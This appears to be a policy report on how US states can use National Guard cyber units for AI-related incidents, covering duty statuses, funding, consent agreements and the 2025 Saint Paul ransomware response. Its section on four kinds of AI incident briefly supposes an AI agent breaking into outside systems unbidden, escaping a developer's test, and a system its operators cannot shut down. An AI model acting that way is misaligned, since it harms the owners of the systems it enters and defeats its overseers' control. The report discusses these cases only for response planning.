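# Using National Guard Cyber Units to Respond to AI Incidents in US States

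## What Guard cyber units are and what counts as an AI incident

National Guard cyber units are military teams, most of them part-time, that defend computer networks. A governor can order one to help when a cyberattack overwhelms a town, county or school district, and governors have done so repeatedly since 2018. In October 2026, for example, a breach disrupted phones and internet service in North Platte, Nebraska, and surrounding Lincoln County. Officials disconnected software that both governments used, and the county closed its offices and courthouse early. Governor Jim Pillen then signed an emergency proclamation that allowed the state's Guard cyber team to join the response, as Topping reported in *Cyber incident closes offices, disrupts North Platte and Lincoln County phones* (2026). The Nebraska Emergency Management Agency, a civilian body, coordinated the help.

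The same arrangement could in principle work for an AI incident, meaning an event in which the use, failure or unintended action of an AI system causes or threatens serious harm. Some AI incidents would look much like the one in North Platte, but others would have little in common with it.

### State and federal roles

The National Guard dates its origin to the colonial militia of 1636 and is still made up of separate forces, one for each of the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. General Steven Nordhaus's *2027 Posture Statement* (2026) to the Senate put the combined strength of these 54 forces at 435,000 members. Nordhaus heads the National Guard Bureau, the Pentagon office that deals with the state forces. About three-quarters of the members belong to the Army National Guard and the rest to the Air National Guard. Most have civilian jobs and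 train one weekend a month and two weeks a year.

The Guard's double role has its origins in the Constitution, which left the militias largely to the states but gave Congress the power to summon them for national purposes. Twentieth-century laws then made the Guard a reserve of the federal Army and Air Force without taking it away from the governors. Guard soldiers therefore belong to two organisations, and their legal status on a given day (state active duty, Title 32 or Title 10) determines who commands them and who pays them.

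During a flood, wildfire or cyberattack at home, the governor normally keeps command of the Guard, declares the emergency and decides whether to send the Guard. The adjutant general, who heads the state's Guard and in nearly every state answers to the governor, then chooses the unit, the number of people and their orders. If a town's network is attacked, the town still runs it, not the governor or the adjutant general.

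A governor who calls on the Guard's cyber units is using, for a few weeks, a force that the federal government built mainly for other purposes. In the *National Guard Posture Statement for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), Nordhaus described the cyber force as "principally organized, trained and equipped" for the needs of the Defense Department, though commanders can direct it to help others.

### The kinds of cyber unit

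The Guard formed its first small network defence teams in 1999, in case computers failed at the turn of the year 2000. Jeffrey Caton gives their history in a 2019 monograph for the U.S. Army War College, *Examining the Roles of Army Reserve Component Forces in Military Cyberspace Operations*. The teams have been called defensive cyberspace operations elements since 2017. Each of the 54 Guards has one, and Caton says they usually have eight to ten people, although South Carolina built a team of 16. Their first duty is to protect the Guard's own network, which links about 3,000 armories. They can also help civilian agencies, and they are often the nearest military help because every governor has a team.

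A cyber protection team is larger and more specialised. The standard Army Guard team has 39 members: 7 officers, 16 warrant officers (technical specialists who rank between officers and enlisted soldiers) and 16 enlisted soldiers. They work in five squads under a small headquarters. One squad protects the network from the inside, one hunts for intruders, and one plays the attacker to expose weak points. A fourth checks the team's own readiness, and the fifth gives technical support.

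The Army Guard formed its first cyber protection team in October 2013 and planned for eleven, ten of them from the states. In Caton's list of those ten, only Georgia, California and Minnesota were to have a whole team each. The other seven teams drew their members from two, three or four states. For example, Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi shared one team, and Nebraska, Missouri and Arkansas shared another. A governor in one of these states may well have only part of a team to call out.

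Maryland is unusual in having a full-time team, the 169th, with 38 members. The National Guard Bureau says the team can be recalled in four hours. Part-time Guard members have to step away from their other jobs before they can respond.

The Air National Guard's equivalents are cyberspace operations squadrons. Those that can act as cyber protection teams typically have 35 people in the same five-part layout, but not every squadron does defensive work. National Guard Magazine's *At the Front* (2023) describes a Maryland group of more than 350 people with five squadrons: two for offensive operations and one each for defence, intelligence and support. The defensive squadron also has federal duties. It typically sends 44 airmen on a six-month mobilisation, then usually does not mobilise again for two and a half years. The number of squadrons is therefore a poor guide to how many people could help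 a county at short notice.

National totals are unclear. The Defense Department counted 59 cyber units in 38 states in 2019, according to StateScoop's *Ransomware now part of the regular drill for National Guard, generals say*, and the Guard's chief at the time put their strength at more than 3,900 people. The National Guard Association of the United States, which lobbies for the Guard, repeated the figures of 3,900 people and 59 units in a 2025 fact sheet, *Continued National Guard Integration in the Total Cyber Mission & Training*. In April 2026 Nordhaus again told senators that the force had 3,900 cyber operators. Schroeder's *Utilization of National Guard Cyber Forces in Title 32 Status*, a doctoral dissertation from March 2026, gives a figure of over 4,000.

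An itemised count is much lower. In October 2023 National Guard Magazine printed a National Guard Bureau list with 985 people in Army Guard cyber units and 1,510 in Air Guard ones, 2,495 in total. The list has 27 Army units, including the eleven protection teams, and 22 Air units, of which 19 are squadrons. It leaves out the defensive cyberspace operations elements, which have eight to ten people each. Including them would add about 500 people and still leave a gap of about 900, possibly because the larger total includes staff who run the Guard's own communications. *Defense Civil Support* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, treated those staffs as one of three types of Guard cyber capability. Until someone publishes a newer breakdown, it seems safest to read 4,000 as roughly everyone with a cyber job and 2,500 as the people in named cyber units.

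The force is growing, mostly on the Air side. The Air National Guard announced that Ohio has turned an airlift wing into a cyberspace wing and that Utah has converted two air control squadrons. In February 2026, the Air Force said that Georgia and Iowa would also gain cyber units, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Guard Cuts Tactical Air Control Units, Adds Cyber Operators*. New units will not add responders right away, because the commander of the Maryland group estimates that training a cyber operator takes two to three years.

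Nordhaus reported that the Guard activated more than 400 cyber specialists in 2025 to respond to intrusions against state and local governments. That is about a tenth of the Guard's cyber force.

### Responding to ransomware, step by step

Incident response means detecting, containing and investigating a harmful event in computer systems, removing its cause, and restoring service. Ransomware is a good example because it is the incident Guard teams handle most often in local government. Governing's *What Do Ransomware Attacks Truly Cost?* (2026) describes it as one of the most likely major emergencies for state and local governments.

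Ransomware is software that makes a victim's systems unusable, generally by encrypting the files, so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The encryption comes near the end of the attack, after the criminals have looked for weaknesses in the network, stolen login names and passwords, and used them to get in and spread. Many also copy files first, so they can threaten to publish them if the victim has good backups and refuses to pay.

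Endpoint detection software, a program on each computer that reports and blocks suspicious activity, may detect the incident, but just as often a clerk discovers it when files will not open. The staff then try to contain the damage by disconnecting infected machines and suspending stolen accounts. This is disruptive because it usually means switching off services that still work, as North Platte and Lincoln County did with their shared software.

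Investigation starts before containment is finished. Responders read logs and examine machines to learn how the attackers entered, how far they got and whether they are still inside. A town that skips this step and restores its files with the original weakness still open can expect a second attack. Once responders know the extent of the intrusion, they delete the malicious software, close hidden accounts, replace passwords and fix the weakness. Last, staff rebuild systems from clean backups in order of importance and watch for signs that the intruder has returned. Choosing that order, such as whether to restore payroll before property records, is as much a public decision as a technical one.

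Real responses are less orderly than this, and NIST, the federal standards agency, no longer treats incident response as a separate activity. Its current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), ties detection, response and recovery to an organisation's everyday management of cyber risk. A Guard team arrives only for the last part of that work and cannot make up for an organisation's failure to keep backups.

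*New York Guard's Cyber team strengthens online battle skills* (Durr, 2026) describes a February 2026 exercise in which 34 soldiers responded to simulated ransomware at an electricity company. After their leaders spent two days planning, the soldiers found how the attacker got in, removed the ransomware, strengthened the defences and set up monitoring, finishing half a day early. Most members of the New York and New Jersey team, which led the effort, work in computer security in civilian life. The exercise used a simulator and what one officer called a classic attack, so it is better evidence of the team's method than of how fast it would work on a badly damaged county network with missing documentation.

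The team works out what to do and then helps the victim's own technicians do it, which bears on who is in charge. Its commander told Durr that "nothing is done without approval". In Soucy's *Guard cyber teams key asset in cyber defense* (2019), Guard leaders described a similar division of labour for election security, in which state IT staff do the typing with Guard members beside them. They said the Guard hands any crime scene to law enforcement or the FBI. Peck's *Maryland Guard Cyber Teams Build Momentum in Protecting Statewide Networks* (2025) reports that Maryland airmen also worked alongside civilian staff when they responded to an attack on the state government's network in autumn 2025, assessing the damage and advising on recovery.

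### Four kinds of AI incident

All of this assumes a human attacker, an ordinary network and a victim who wants help. AI incidents can lack any of the three. It helps to sort them into four kinds by what went wrong:

1. An *AI-assisted attack* is one in which people attack with the help of AI. A gang might use a model to find a flaw in a county's server and write the ransomware. The intent is human and the damaged systems are ordinary ones, but the attack may move faster or hit more places at once.
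2. An *agent intrusion* happens when an AI agent enters or misuses outside systems without being told to. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running programs or using websites. One that a company has asked to collect data might break into a hospital's server to get it. There may be no criminal and no ransom note, and the fullest record of what the agent did usually sits with the developer, the company that trained the model.
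3. An *AI service failure* is the breakdown of an AI system that a public service relies on. Software that sorts emergency calls might start sending ambulances to the wrong addresses. Nobody has broken in, so there may be no intruder to hunt.
4. An *AI facility incident* is a dangerous event inside a developer or a data centre, for instance the theft of a powerful model, or a system under test that its operators cannot shut down. It takes place on private property, and state officials may not know about it unless the company tells them.

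These categories describe what caused an incident, which responders don't know when they first see its effects. City staff who notice strange logins cannot tell whether a person or an agent is behind them. One event can also belong to two categories. If an agent escapes from a developer's test and gets into the city's network, the developer has an AI facility incident and the city has an agent intrusion. Requiring responders to settle on the right category before they act would waste the first day, when disconnecting the affected machines is probably right whichever category applies.

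Guard teams have begun to train with AI. Cyber Shield, the Defense Department's largest unclassified cyber defence exercise, included AI in July 2026 and involved more than 800 military personnel (Ramirez-Rodriguez, *Cyber Shield 2026 Validates Guard Cyber Readiness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, 2026). In the central scenario, a human opposing team attacked electrical power, so the exercise is useful practice for responding to an AI-assisted attack but much less useful for responding to a failed call-sorting system.

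States could certainly use the extra people. Their technology and security chiefs say they need more money, staff and training to protect water, energy and healthcare (Jones, 2026, *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat*). In a crisis, states lack surge capacity, which means extra trained people and equipment available for a short time when the usual staff cannot cope. Can Guard teams supply it in each of the four kinds of AI incident, while civilians lead the response and the governor keeps command?

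## Choosing the legal status: state active duty, Title 32 or Title 10

A Guard member can do the same technical work in all three legal statuses, but the status affects command, pay and who is held responsible for a mistake.

For almost any AI incident within one state, state active duty is the right status to start with because the governor can order it without federal approval, but the state pays for it. Title 32 provides federal money while the governor stays in command, so states have spent years trying to get it for cyber responses, though they still can't count on it.

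### The three statuses compared

| | State active duty | Title 32 | Title 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders it | The governor, under state law | The governor, with approval from the president or defence secretary | The president or federal defence officials, under powers from Congress |
| Who commands | The governor | The governor | The president |
| Who pays | Normally the state | The federal government | The federal government |
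| Allowed missions | Whatever state law permits, including disaster and cyber response | Training, and other duty that fits a section of Title 32 | Federal military missions, including approved help to civilian bodies |
| Does the Posse Comitatus Act apply? | No | Generally not, while the governor commands | Yes |
| Who answers for damage to others | The state, within the limits of its own law | Usually the federal government | Usually the federal government |
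| Who covers a member's injury | The state, often through workers' compensation | The federal government | The federal government |

The District of Columbia is an exception. Its mayor does not command its Guard, which is always under federal control.

Governors have used state active duty for cyber work since at least March 2018. *Cyberspace Multiplier*, a legal survey (Dugas, 2022), describes how Governor John Hickenlooper of Colorado declared the first state emergency over a cyber incident that month, after ransomware disabled more than 2,000 computers at the state's transportation department. The declaration let Hickenlooper call out the Guard and put $2 million into the response. Officials refused to pay the ransom and took two weeks to restore the systems. Before the 2020 elections, Guard members on state active duty in Colorado, Delaware, Illinois and Washington helped defend election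 networks.

Whether a Guard team is a state or federal force depends on which government commands and controls it, not which one pays it, as a federal appeals court held in a 1999 ruling that Dugas cites. Humpal (2026) points out in *Command Responsibility at Home* that even when governors have command, the federal government can still pressure them to meet its requirements by tying these to funds, equipment and readiness assessments.

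The Posse Comitatus Act bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law unless Congress or the Constitution allows it. Courts have consistently let Guard members work on drug enforcement under Title 32 because members in that status are not in federal service, though Dugas sees some doubt about missions in which the president or the Pentagon is closely involved. The Act seldom matters to a recovery team, since rebuilding servers is not law enforcement, but it would matter if members searched a suspect's computer or gathered evidence for a prosecution.

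Liability is harder to predict. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government over its employees' negligence, treats Guard members on duty under section 502 of Title 32 as federal employees. Section 715 of the U.S. Code's *Title 32—National Guard* also provides a procedure for settling claims over damage and injury. Even so, a county might not be compensated if a Guard team wipes the wrong server, because the Tort Claims Act excludes claims over officials' discretionary judgements. In state active duty, liability depends on state law, and many states cap claims against themselves or bar some kinds altogether.

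The president or defence officials invoke Title 10, so the choice is not really the governor's, and members then take orders from federal commanders. Defense Department guidance allows federalising the Guard for this kind of response only in extreme circumstances. The main benefit to the country is that members can join federal missions. GovCIO Media & Research's *Study Highlights Untapped Potential of National Guard in Cyber Missions* notes that Guard members in Title 32 status cannot take part in offensive operations against a foreign adversary.

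If state and federal forces work on the same incident, one officer can command both under an arrangement called dual-status command. The defence secretary must authorise it and the governor must consent. The officer keeps the two chains of command separate, giving state orders to state forces and federal orders to federal ones. Dugas found no public example of dual-status command in a cyber response. In one cyber exercise, some military responders were outside the dual-status commander's control, and the responders' efforts were poorly coordinated.

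### Section 502(f) and the problem of federal money

Section 502 of Title 32 is mostly about training. It requires weekend drills and two weeks of training a year, and subsection (f) lets the Army and Air Force order members to perform additional "training or other duty". This duty may include support for missions that a unit undertakes at the request of the president or the defence secretary, but the subsection does not mention requests from governors.

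"Other duty" can be read generously to cover a governor's cyber mission already, because "may include" introduces examples, not a complete list. A stricter reading is that Congress named the people who can ask and left governors out. Dugas calls the provision arguably the most ambiguous in Title 32, and therefore the most permissive. That ambiguity is little help to a governor in the first days of an incident, because someone in Washington has to approve the duty and find money for it, and an official can delay the request simply out of caution.

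Governors can also request funding under Chapter 9 of Title 32, which allows the defence secretary to fund homeland defence activities. The law defines these as the military protection of US territory or people, or of infrastructure that the secretary considers critical to national security, from "a threat or aggression against the United States". Dugas thinks any major cyber incident could reasonably qualify, citing General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, who said in 2021 that ransomware becomes a national security issue once it affects the nation.

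That argument works best for an AI-assisted attack, such as one by a foreign gang on a regional power company. It seems hard to apply to an AI service failure, which involves no attack. An agent intrusion falls between the two. The damage may look like an attack, but a governor could not count on the Pentagon to treat a company's runaway data-collection program as aggression against the country.

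Training offers a third, narrower route. According to a 2018 handbook for military lawyers, which Dugas cites, units in Title 32 status may support others incidentally as long as training is the main purpose. A weekend spent checking a county's defences fits that rule, but a two-week emergency response doesn't, because its main purpose is recovery.

Schroeder's research on Title 32 is only partly encouraging for AI incident response. Schroeder found few legal limits on Guard cyber support to the Defense Department, and Wisconsin Guard members have done this kind of work for a federal customer since 2021. Schroeder told GovCIO Media & Research that unclear rules had made officials hesitant to go further, and named state-led incident response as a near-term use. But the Wisconsin members do this work on drill weekends that the federal government already funds, while a county facing an incident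 needs extra days of duty at short notice, which someone has to pay for.

### The bills meant to settle it

In October 2020, Senators Maggie Hassan and John Cornyn proposed a one-sentence fix to section 502(f) that would have added cybersecurity missions that a unit undertakes "at the request of the Governor of the State concerned to protect critical infrastructure". States were then paying for their Guards' election cyber duty themselves, according to Route Fifty's *New Bill Would Codify States' Ability to Use Federally Funded National Guard* (2020). The bill was not included in the defence act for fiscal year 2021, and the senators reintroduced it the next year, according to Defense Daily's *Cornyn, Hassan Reintroduce National Guard Cyber Security Bill*. Representatives Andy Kim and Joe Wilson introduced a House version. The National Guard Association of the United States endorsed it in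 *Cyber Bill Would Bolster Guard Response*.

Congress has not added the sentence. An amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026) would have added counter-drone work to the list in section 502(f) as item C, after the same two items that were there when the senators began. The amendment shows how easily Congress could name a mission, but naming one would not be enough. Dugas objected that the Hassan–Cornyn bill would have made the Guard's authority clearer while leaving the Defense Department free to decide whether to pay.

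Congress has mostly ordered studies. Shortly before the fiscal 2021 defence act passed, StateScoop reported that it could give Guard units broader abilities to respond to cyberattacks. The act required the Defense Department to review its rules on Guard cyber responses and to clarify when a response counts as homeland defence that the department pays for. It also authorised a pilot programme for one state's Guard to give remote technical help to another's (text on govinfo). The review was due at the end of 2021 but was still not public when Dugas wrote in February 2022. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in July that the Senate's fiscal 2026 bill would require another assessment of the Guard's authorities in each status, particularly Title 32.

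The fiscal 2027 bill is unlikely to end the argument. NGAUS's *FY27 HASC Markup* (2026) lists the Guard provisions in the House Armed Services Committee's version, and none deals with federal pay for state cyber responses. The closest are a briefing on the Guard's cybersecurity readiness and a report on obstacles to consolidating its duty statuses. NGAUS is lobbying for faster transfers from Title 32 to Title 10, which would help with federal missions but would not fund a governor's missions.

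The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Congress had still not passed the bill on 3 December, when the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards passing it in a year-end package (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). A state planning for 2027 should assume that it will pay for its own cyber call-ups.

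### Federal policy on help, equipment and advice

Defense Department policy accepts cyber incidents as a reason for the military to help civilian authorities. A 2015 manual added them to a list that already included natural disasters and attacks on the country. Under the federal government's 2016 plan for national cyber incidents, Guard members are expected to support civilian authorities on state missions.

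The department's Policy Memorandum 16-002 is more specific. It covers cyber support that members give outside bodies during military training, and the Guard's use of federal networks, software and hardware for state cyber work. Because the memorandum dates from May 2016, the adjutant general's lawyers should confirm which parts remain in force, and whether the National Guard Bureau has added conditions, before a plan relies on it.

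Under the department's immediate response authority, a military commander may be able to act before the usual approvals arrive if civilians request help to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great property damage. That would not cover a locked payroll file, though it could well cover a broken emergency-call system. The current limit is 72 hours, and NGAUS reports that the House committee's bill would extend it to a week.

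Much of the equipment a Guard team trains with is federal property, and under section 710 of Title 32 it remains so after the Army or Air Force issues it to a state. Using it requires separate permission, and a state that uses it in state active duty may have to reimburse the federal government. Those reimbursements go to the US Treasury, according to NGAUS (2025). A Senate proposal for fiscal 2026 would have sent them instead to the National Guard Bureau, which could presumably have used the money to replace equipment the units wore out.

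Software can be more awkward than hardware, because a licence for military networks may not allow installation on a hospital's computers. The simplest solution is for the state to buy laptops and licences for its team in advance. The victim can instead buy endpoint detection software in its own name and have Guard members help install it.

A plan also has to specify whether the team will only advise, as the Maryland airmen did in 2025, or operate, which means holding administrator passwords and changing the network. State active duty does not automatically rule out operating, but advising is the better default. Advising leaves decisions with the people who know what each server does and who have to run the network after the team leaves. It also makes it easier to establish who was responsible if something breaks.

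Advice from Guard members helps only if local staff can act on it. A small town with one part-time IT contractor may need Guard members to do the work themselves, and the written agreement should then name the systems they can change and the official who approves each change.

### Consent, confidentiality and data

The network's owner should consent in writing before anyone on the team logs in, even when the governor has ordered the mission. Liability under federal computer-crime law depends largely on whether access was authorised, and a governor's order does not authorise access to a network that belongs to someone else, such as a county or a private hospital. Someone who can bind the organisation, such as a county executive or a hospital's chief executive, should sign the consent. The IT manager who first called for help often lacks that authority. If the victim is a private utility, state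 lawyers should also check that state law allows the Guard to help private bodies.

The agreement should state which systems the team can enter and on what dates, what it can install, and who can order a service disconnected. The owner should be able to stop the work at any time. The team should promise to remove its tools and accounts when it leaves and hand over a record of every change. The owner should also tell its cyber insurer early, since some policies require the insurer's approval before outside responders start work.

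The agreement should set stricter terms for data than for access. An investigator who copies a hospital's server to look for malicious software may also copy thousands of patient records. Federal health privacy law normally requires a contract before an outside body handles such records on a hospital's behalf, and separate rules protect student and police records. Defense Department rules also restrict what its personnel can collect and keep about people in the United States. The easiest way to comply with these rules is to analyse data on the owner's equipment and take away only technical evidence, such as a malware sample. If the team must keep a copy, the agreement should specify where it will be kept, for how long and who will delete it. A utility will also want to know whether a journalist or litigant could get the copy from the state under public-records law.

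The owner should decide in advance who else can see the findings. DefenseScoop describes a tool, Cyber 9-Line, that Guard units can use to report incidents to Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force. The force can analyse the malware and send back advice, and it may also act against the attacker overseas. This help is useful, but a county that thought it was dealing only with its own state's Guard might not expect a federal military headquarters to receive its logs.

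An organisation can consent to the Guard examining only the systems it owns. If a county's call-sorting software runs on a supplier's servers, the county cannot authorise the Guard to examine them. It also cannot give the Guard access to a developer's records of what an AI agent did. The most it can do beforehand is require its suppliers by contract to cooperate, which will not help with a developer it has never dealt with.

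A company also cannot avoid these limits by paying for a Guard team from a neighboring state. Section 329 of Title 32 of the U.S. Code (2023) bars privately funded orders that send Guard members across a state border for Title 32 or Title 10 duty, except in a major disaster or emergency.

### One team under each status

Suppose an AI agent has broken into a county's network and 20 Guard members go to help for 14 days. Assume each person costs $250 a day in pay and allowances and $175 a day in lodging, meals and travel, under any of the three statuses. These are round numbers for illustration, and a real plan needs the state's own pay table. For 280 person-days, pay comes to $70,000 and travel to $49,000, for a total of $119,000.

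| | State active duty | Title 32 | Title 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State pays | $119,000, plus any charge for federal equipment | Nothing, if Washington approves the duty | Nothing for pay and travel |
| Federal government pays | Nothing | $119,000 | $119,000 |
| Who can move the team to another job | The governor | The governor | A federal commander |
| When work can start | Once the governor signs and the members arrive | Once federal approval also arrives | Once federal orders arrive |

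The governor loses command only under Title 10. Suppose the agent is found on the network of a hospital across the state on the sixth day. In state active duty or Title 32, the governor can have the adjutant general send five of the 20 members there that afternoon. Under Title 10, the governor would have to ask a federal commander, who may have more urgent work elsewhere. In all three cases, the hospital has to agree before the five can access its network.

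The governor can also change the team's status partway through. If the team starts in state active duty and federal approval takes effect on the fifth day, the state pays for 80 person-days, or $34,000, and the federal government pays the other $85,000. The state should not assume that the federal government will reimburse it for the first four days.

On these figures, a governor who holds the team back until federal money arrives risks days of extra damage to save at most $119,000. By comparison, Colorado put $2 million into its response in 2018. A request for Title 32 funding would be well worth the paperwork in a long, widespread incident, since 200 people for 60 days would cost $5.1 million at the same rates.

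### A decision rule and some likely mistakes

The team should start in state active duty. If the job looks long or large enough for its cost to matter, the state should request Title 32 funding the same day and let the team work while the federal government decides. Title 10 suits only work that needs federal command or powers, such as action against an attacker abroad. If the Guard members helping the county transfer to Title 10, the state should arrange for someone else to finish the county's recovery.

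The most likely mistake is to plan as though Title 32 funding were guaranteed. The plan should name the state account to use if the federal government refuses the funding. The opposite mistake is to turn down Title 32 money for fear of losing command, because the governor keeps command under Title 32.

A change of status can also leave agreements out of date. An agreement that makes the state responsible for damage may be wrong from the day the team moves to Title 32, so it should set out the terms for both statuses from the start. The orders should run without a gap, because a member who is hurt on a day between two sets of orders may find that neither government accepts the claim.

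## Requesting a team and using it in one city: Minnesota since 2025

Minnesota has called up National Guard cyber personnel on state active duty twice, for the city of Saint Paul in July 2025 and for Winona County in April 2026. The state has a written procedure for requests, and Saint Paul gave legislators a daily record of its response. These documents let planners elsewhere follow a mission from the first phone call to the team's departure.

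### From the first call to the team's arrival

A victim begins a request for a team by phone. Briefing slides in the Minnesota National Guard's *Cyber Coordination Cell* list three places to call: the state duty officer, who takes emergency calls for state agencies; the Guard's joint operations centre; and the security centre of Minnesota IT Services, the state's technology agency. Organisations that already use the agency's services should call the agency first. Requests made through any of the three go to the governor's office.

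The cell named in the title is a planning office with four full-time members. They work out in advance who would respond to an incident, get to know the agencies involved and look after the equipment, but they don't respond to incidents themselves. The equipment includes laptops, forensic software, mobile internet connections and network taps (devices that copy traffic so responders can inspect it). The state owns it and keeps it ready, so a team can avoid the permissions and reimbursements that come with federal property.

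While the request moves up, the operations centre can find out what has failed, who is already helping and which members are available. The governor then signs an order. For Winona County, Governor Tim Walz signed *Emergency Executive Order 26-06* (Walz, 2026), which took effect immediately. It authorised the adjutant general to put people and equipment on state active duty and to buy whatever the mission needed, and charged the cost to the state's general fund.

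Walz set no team size, task list or end date. That lets the adjutant general send more people later without going back to the governor, but it leaves the county and the Guard to agree on the tasks. The order also covers assistance "throughout Minnesota", which seems to allow the adjutant general to move part of the team to a second victim. This could save time if an AI agent turned up in several counties' networks in the same week.

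In Saint Paul, the team arrived within "a few hours" of the formal request, Lieutenant Colonel Brian Morgan, who directs the coordination cell, said in the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Why is the National Guard deployed for St. Paul cyberattack?* (2025). The city had warned the Guard a day or two earlier that it might need help. Morgan's staff had also done much of the work before the attack. They knew who would go, and Morgan already had the phone numbers of the FBI, Secret Service and state officials who turned up, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack's fallout* (2025).

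A few hours is probably close to the best case. The Guard's headquarters is in Saint Paul, and Winona County is about two hours away.

### The four activation criteria

The Minnesota National Guard applies the same four criteria to a cyberattack as to any other state emergency:

1. The situation is beyond the capacity of tribal, local and state government, and all civil resources have run out.
2. The necessary help is not available commercially, including under contract.
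3. The public has lost a service, and there is an evident and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare.
4. The Guard does only those tasks that it can perform more efficiently and effectively than any other agency.

Minnesota has applied the first two criteria less strictly than their wording suggests. The slides call the Guard "the Last Resort", and taken literally, the criteria would make a city wait until its contractors and the state had both failed. Saint Paul's private response firm had been working for three days when Walz signed the order, and it kept working alongside the Guard. Winona County also had an outside firm when Walz found that the attack had exceeded "both internal and commercial response capabilities". In practice, "run out" seems to mean that the help already there is not enough. The slides add that a public body with a fixed budget can easily meet the commercial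 criterion, presumably because commercial help it can't afford doesn't count as available.

Minnesota also seems to read the third criterion generously. Walz wrote that the attack had impaired Winona County's ability to provide emergency services, but the county said those services had continued without interruption, according to MPR News' *Walz authorizes National Guard to help Winona County respond to cyberattack* (2026). Emergency calls kept working in Saint Paul too. A victim may therefore not have to wait for a danger to life before asking for help.

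The third criterion could still exclude some AI incidents. If an AI agent copied a county's records without disrupting any services, the county might not meet the criterion even if it badly needed help finding out what the agent took. A failed call-sorting system would meet the third criterion but might not meet the fourth, because the supplier's engineers could probably repair it faster than soldiers who had never seen it.

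The fourth criterion limits what the team does after it arrives, so officials should apply it again whenever someone suggests a new task. When they judge who can do a task "more efficiently," they have to consider speed and the number of people available. Contractors can install software on thousands of computers, for example, but a city may not be able to hire enough of them within a few days.

### Calling too early or too late

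An early call-up takes Guard members away from their jobs and spends state money before anyone knows how bad the incident is. Members sent to a minor incident may also be unavailable for a serious one. Saint Paul's officials first thought they were dealing with a routine attack of the kind cities repel every day. A Guard team that arrived on the first day would have found a few suspicious accounts and servers that city staff had already isolated. It would also have needed its own accounts while the city was still working out which ones the attacker controlled.

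A late call for help gives the attacker more time to spread and wears out the victim's staff. Saint Paul's technology employees worked through the first weekend. Their director, Jaime Wascalus, later told a conference that they were excellent but too few. A late call also delays long, repetitive jobs such as checking every computer.

A city can avoid much of this trade-off by warning the Guard before it formally requests a team, as Saint Paul did. It makes sense to give the warning at the first sign that an intruder has administrator accounts or has reached the backups, since a false alarm at that stage wastes only a few phone calls. The formal request can wait until the city expects to shut down its network or can see that its staff and contractors won't cope.

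Saint Paul had three days between the first alert and the attackers' attempt to encrypt its servers. An AI-assisted attack might leave only a few hours, so a state that expects one should have its lawyers draft the governor's order in advance, with blanks for the victim's name and the date.

### The Saint Paul attack, day by day

The daily record comes from the City of Saint Paul's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025), a package of slides, timelines and a letter that the mayor's office prepared for a legislative hearing. It is a good source for dates and tasks but a weaker one for how well the response went, because the city was describing its own work.

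On Friday 25 July 2025, endpoint detection software flagged unusual behaviour involving high-privilege accounts on a backup server at the city's water utility. Staff disabled the accounts and isolated the affected servers. The city had clean backups from that day, from which it could later rebuild.

By Saturday it was clear that the attacker still had a foothold, and the city hired Moxfive, a private incident response firm. Mayor Melvin Carter mentioned two firms in *Remarks Mayor Carter prepared delivery regarding digital security incident*, but the city's timeline names only Moxfive. On Sunday the city switched off remote access for most employees but kept it for public safety staff.

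On Monday 28 July, the attackers tried to encrypt the city's virtual servers. Officials shut down the whole network and opened the emergency operations centre, where city, county, state and federal responders could work under one structure.

Carter declared a local emergency on Tuesday 29 July and asked for the Guard, and Walz ordered it in that day. The governor's office said the incident had "exceeded the city's response capacity", according to CBS News' *Gov. Walz activates Minnesota National Guard to aid St. Paul after cyberattack*. Walz said on Wednesday that 13 Guard members were in the city.

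The Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Paul employee data could be at risk in cyberattack* reported that the public could still call 911, but the police had lost the use of the computers in their cars and were finding ways to work without them. Many city phone lines had also failed, because most ran over the internet. On 1 August the Guard and several other agencies tested a backup system that gave police cars direct access to dispatch. By 5 August all the police terminals met the security requirements for reconnecting, and the city expected the fire department's terminals to meet them the next day.

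Guard members also began going into city buildings to install new endpoint detection software on every device. The city's timelines give different start dates for this work, 1 August and 2 August. Nine more members arrived on 4 August, and by 6 August the installation was 81% complete. Meanwhile, city staff built a secure temporary route for payroll and paid everyone on time on 8 August.

The largest job was resetting passwords. The city had employees do this in person and get their devices scanned at the same time. Planning took a week. City staff and Guard members trained together on checking identities and scanning devices, and the city set up reset stations and wired connections in an auditorium. Nearly 1,000 employees came on 10 August, and more than 3,000 had finished by the end of 12 August.

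On the second day of the resets, the attackers published files they had stolen from the city's parks department, because the city had refused to pay. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Paul doesn't pay ransom for cyberattack* (2025) identified them as Interlock, a ransomware group. Federal officials had warned about Interlock's methods on 22 July, three days before the city detected the intrusion.

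The Guard ended its mission on 14 August, its 17th day.

### What the Guard did and what others did

The city's record makes it possible to separate the work fairly well:

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Tracing how the attackers got in and what they did | Moxfive for the city; the FBI for the criminal investigation |
| Planning containment and a safe recovery | City staff, with advice from Moxfive |
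| Installing endpoint detection software | City staff and the Guard, with guidance from Moxfive |
| Restoring dispatch access in police and fire vehicles | The Guard, state agencies and the county's emergency communications centre |
| Resetting passwords and scanning devices | City staff and the Guard |
| Strengthening the security of Microsoft systems | The Guard, with Moxfive advising the city on security |
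| Certifying that email was safe | Moxfive |
| Sharing warnings with other local governments | State and federal agencies |

Wascalus, a civilian, was the incident commander throughout the Guard's mission, which fits the model of civilian leadership with the governor in command of the troops. Wascalus told the conference that nobody was "fighting for turf" and credited the relationships the city and the Guard had built beforehand.

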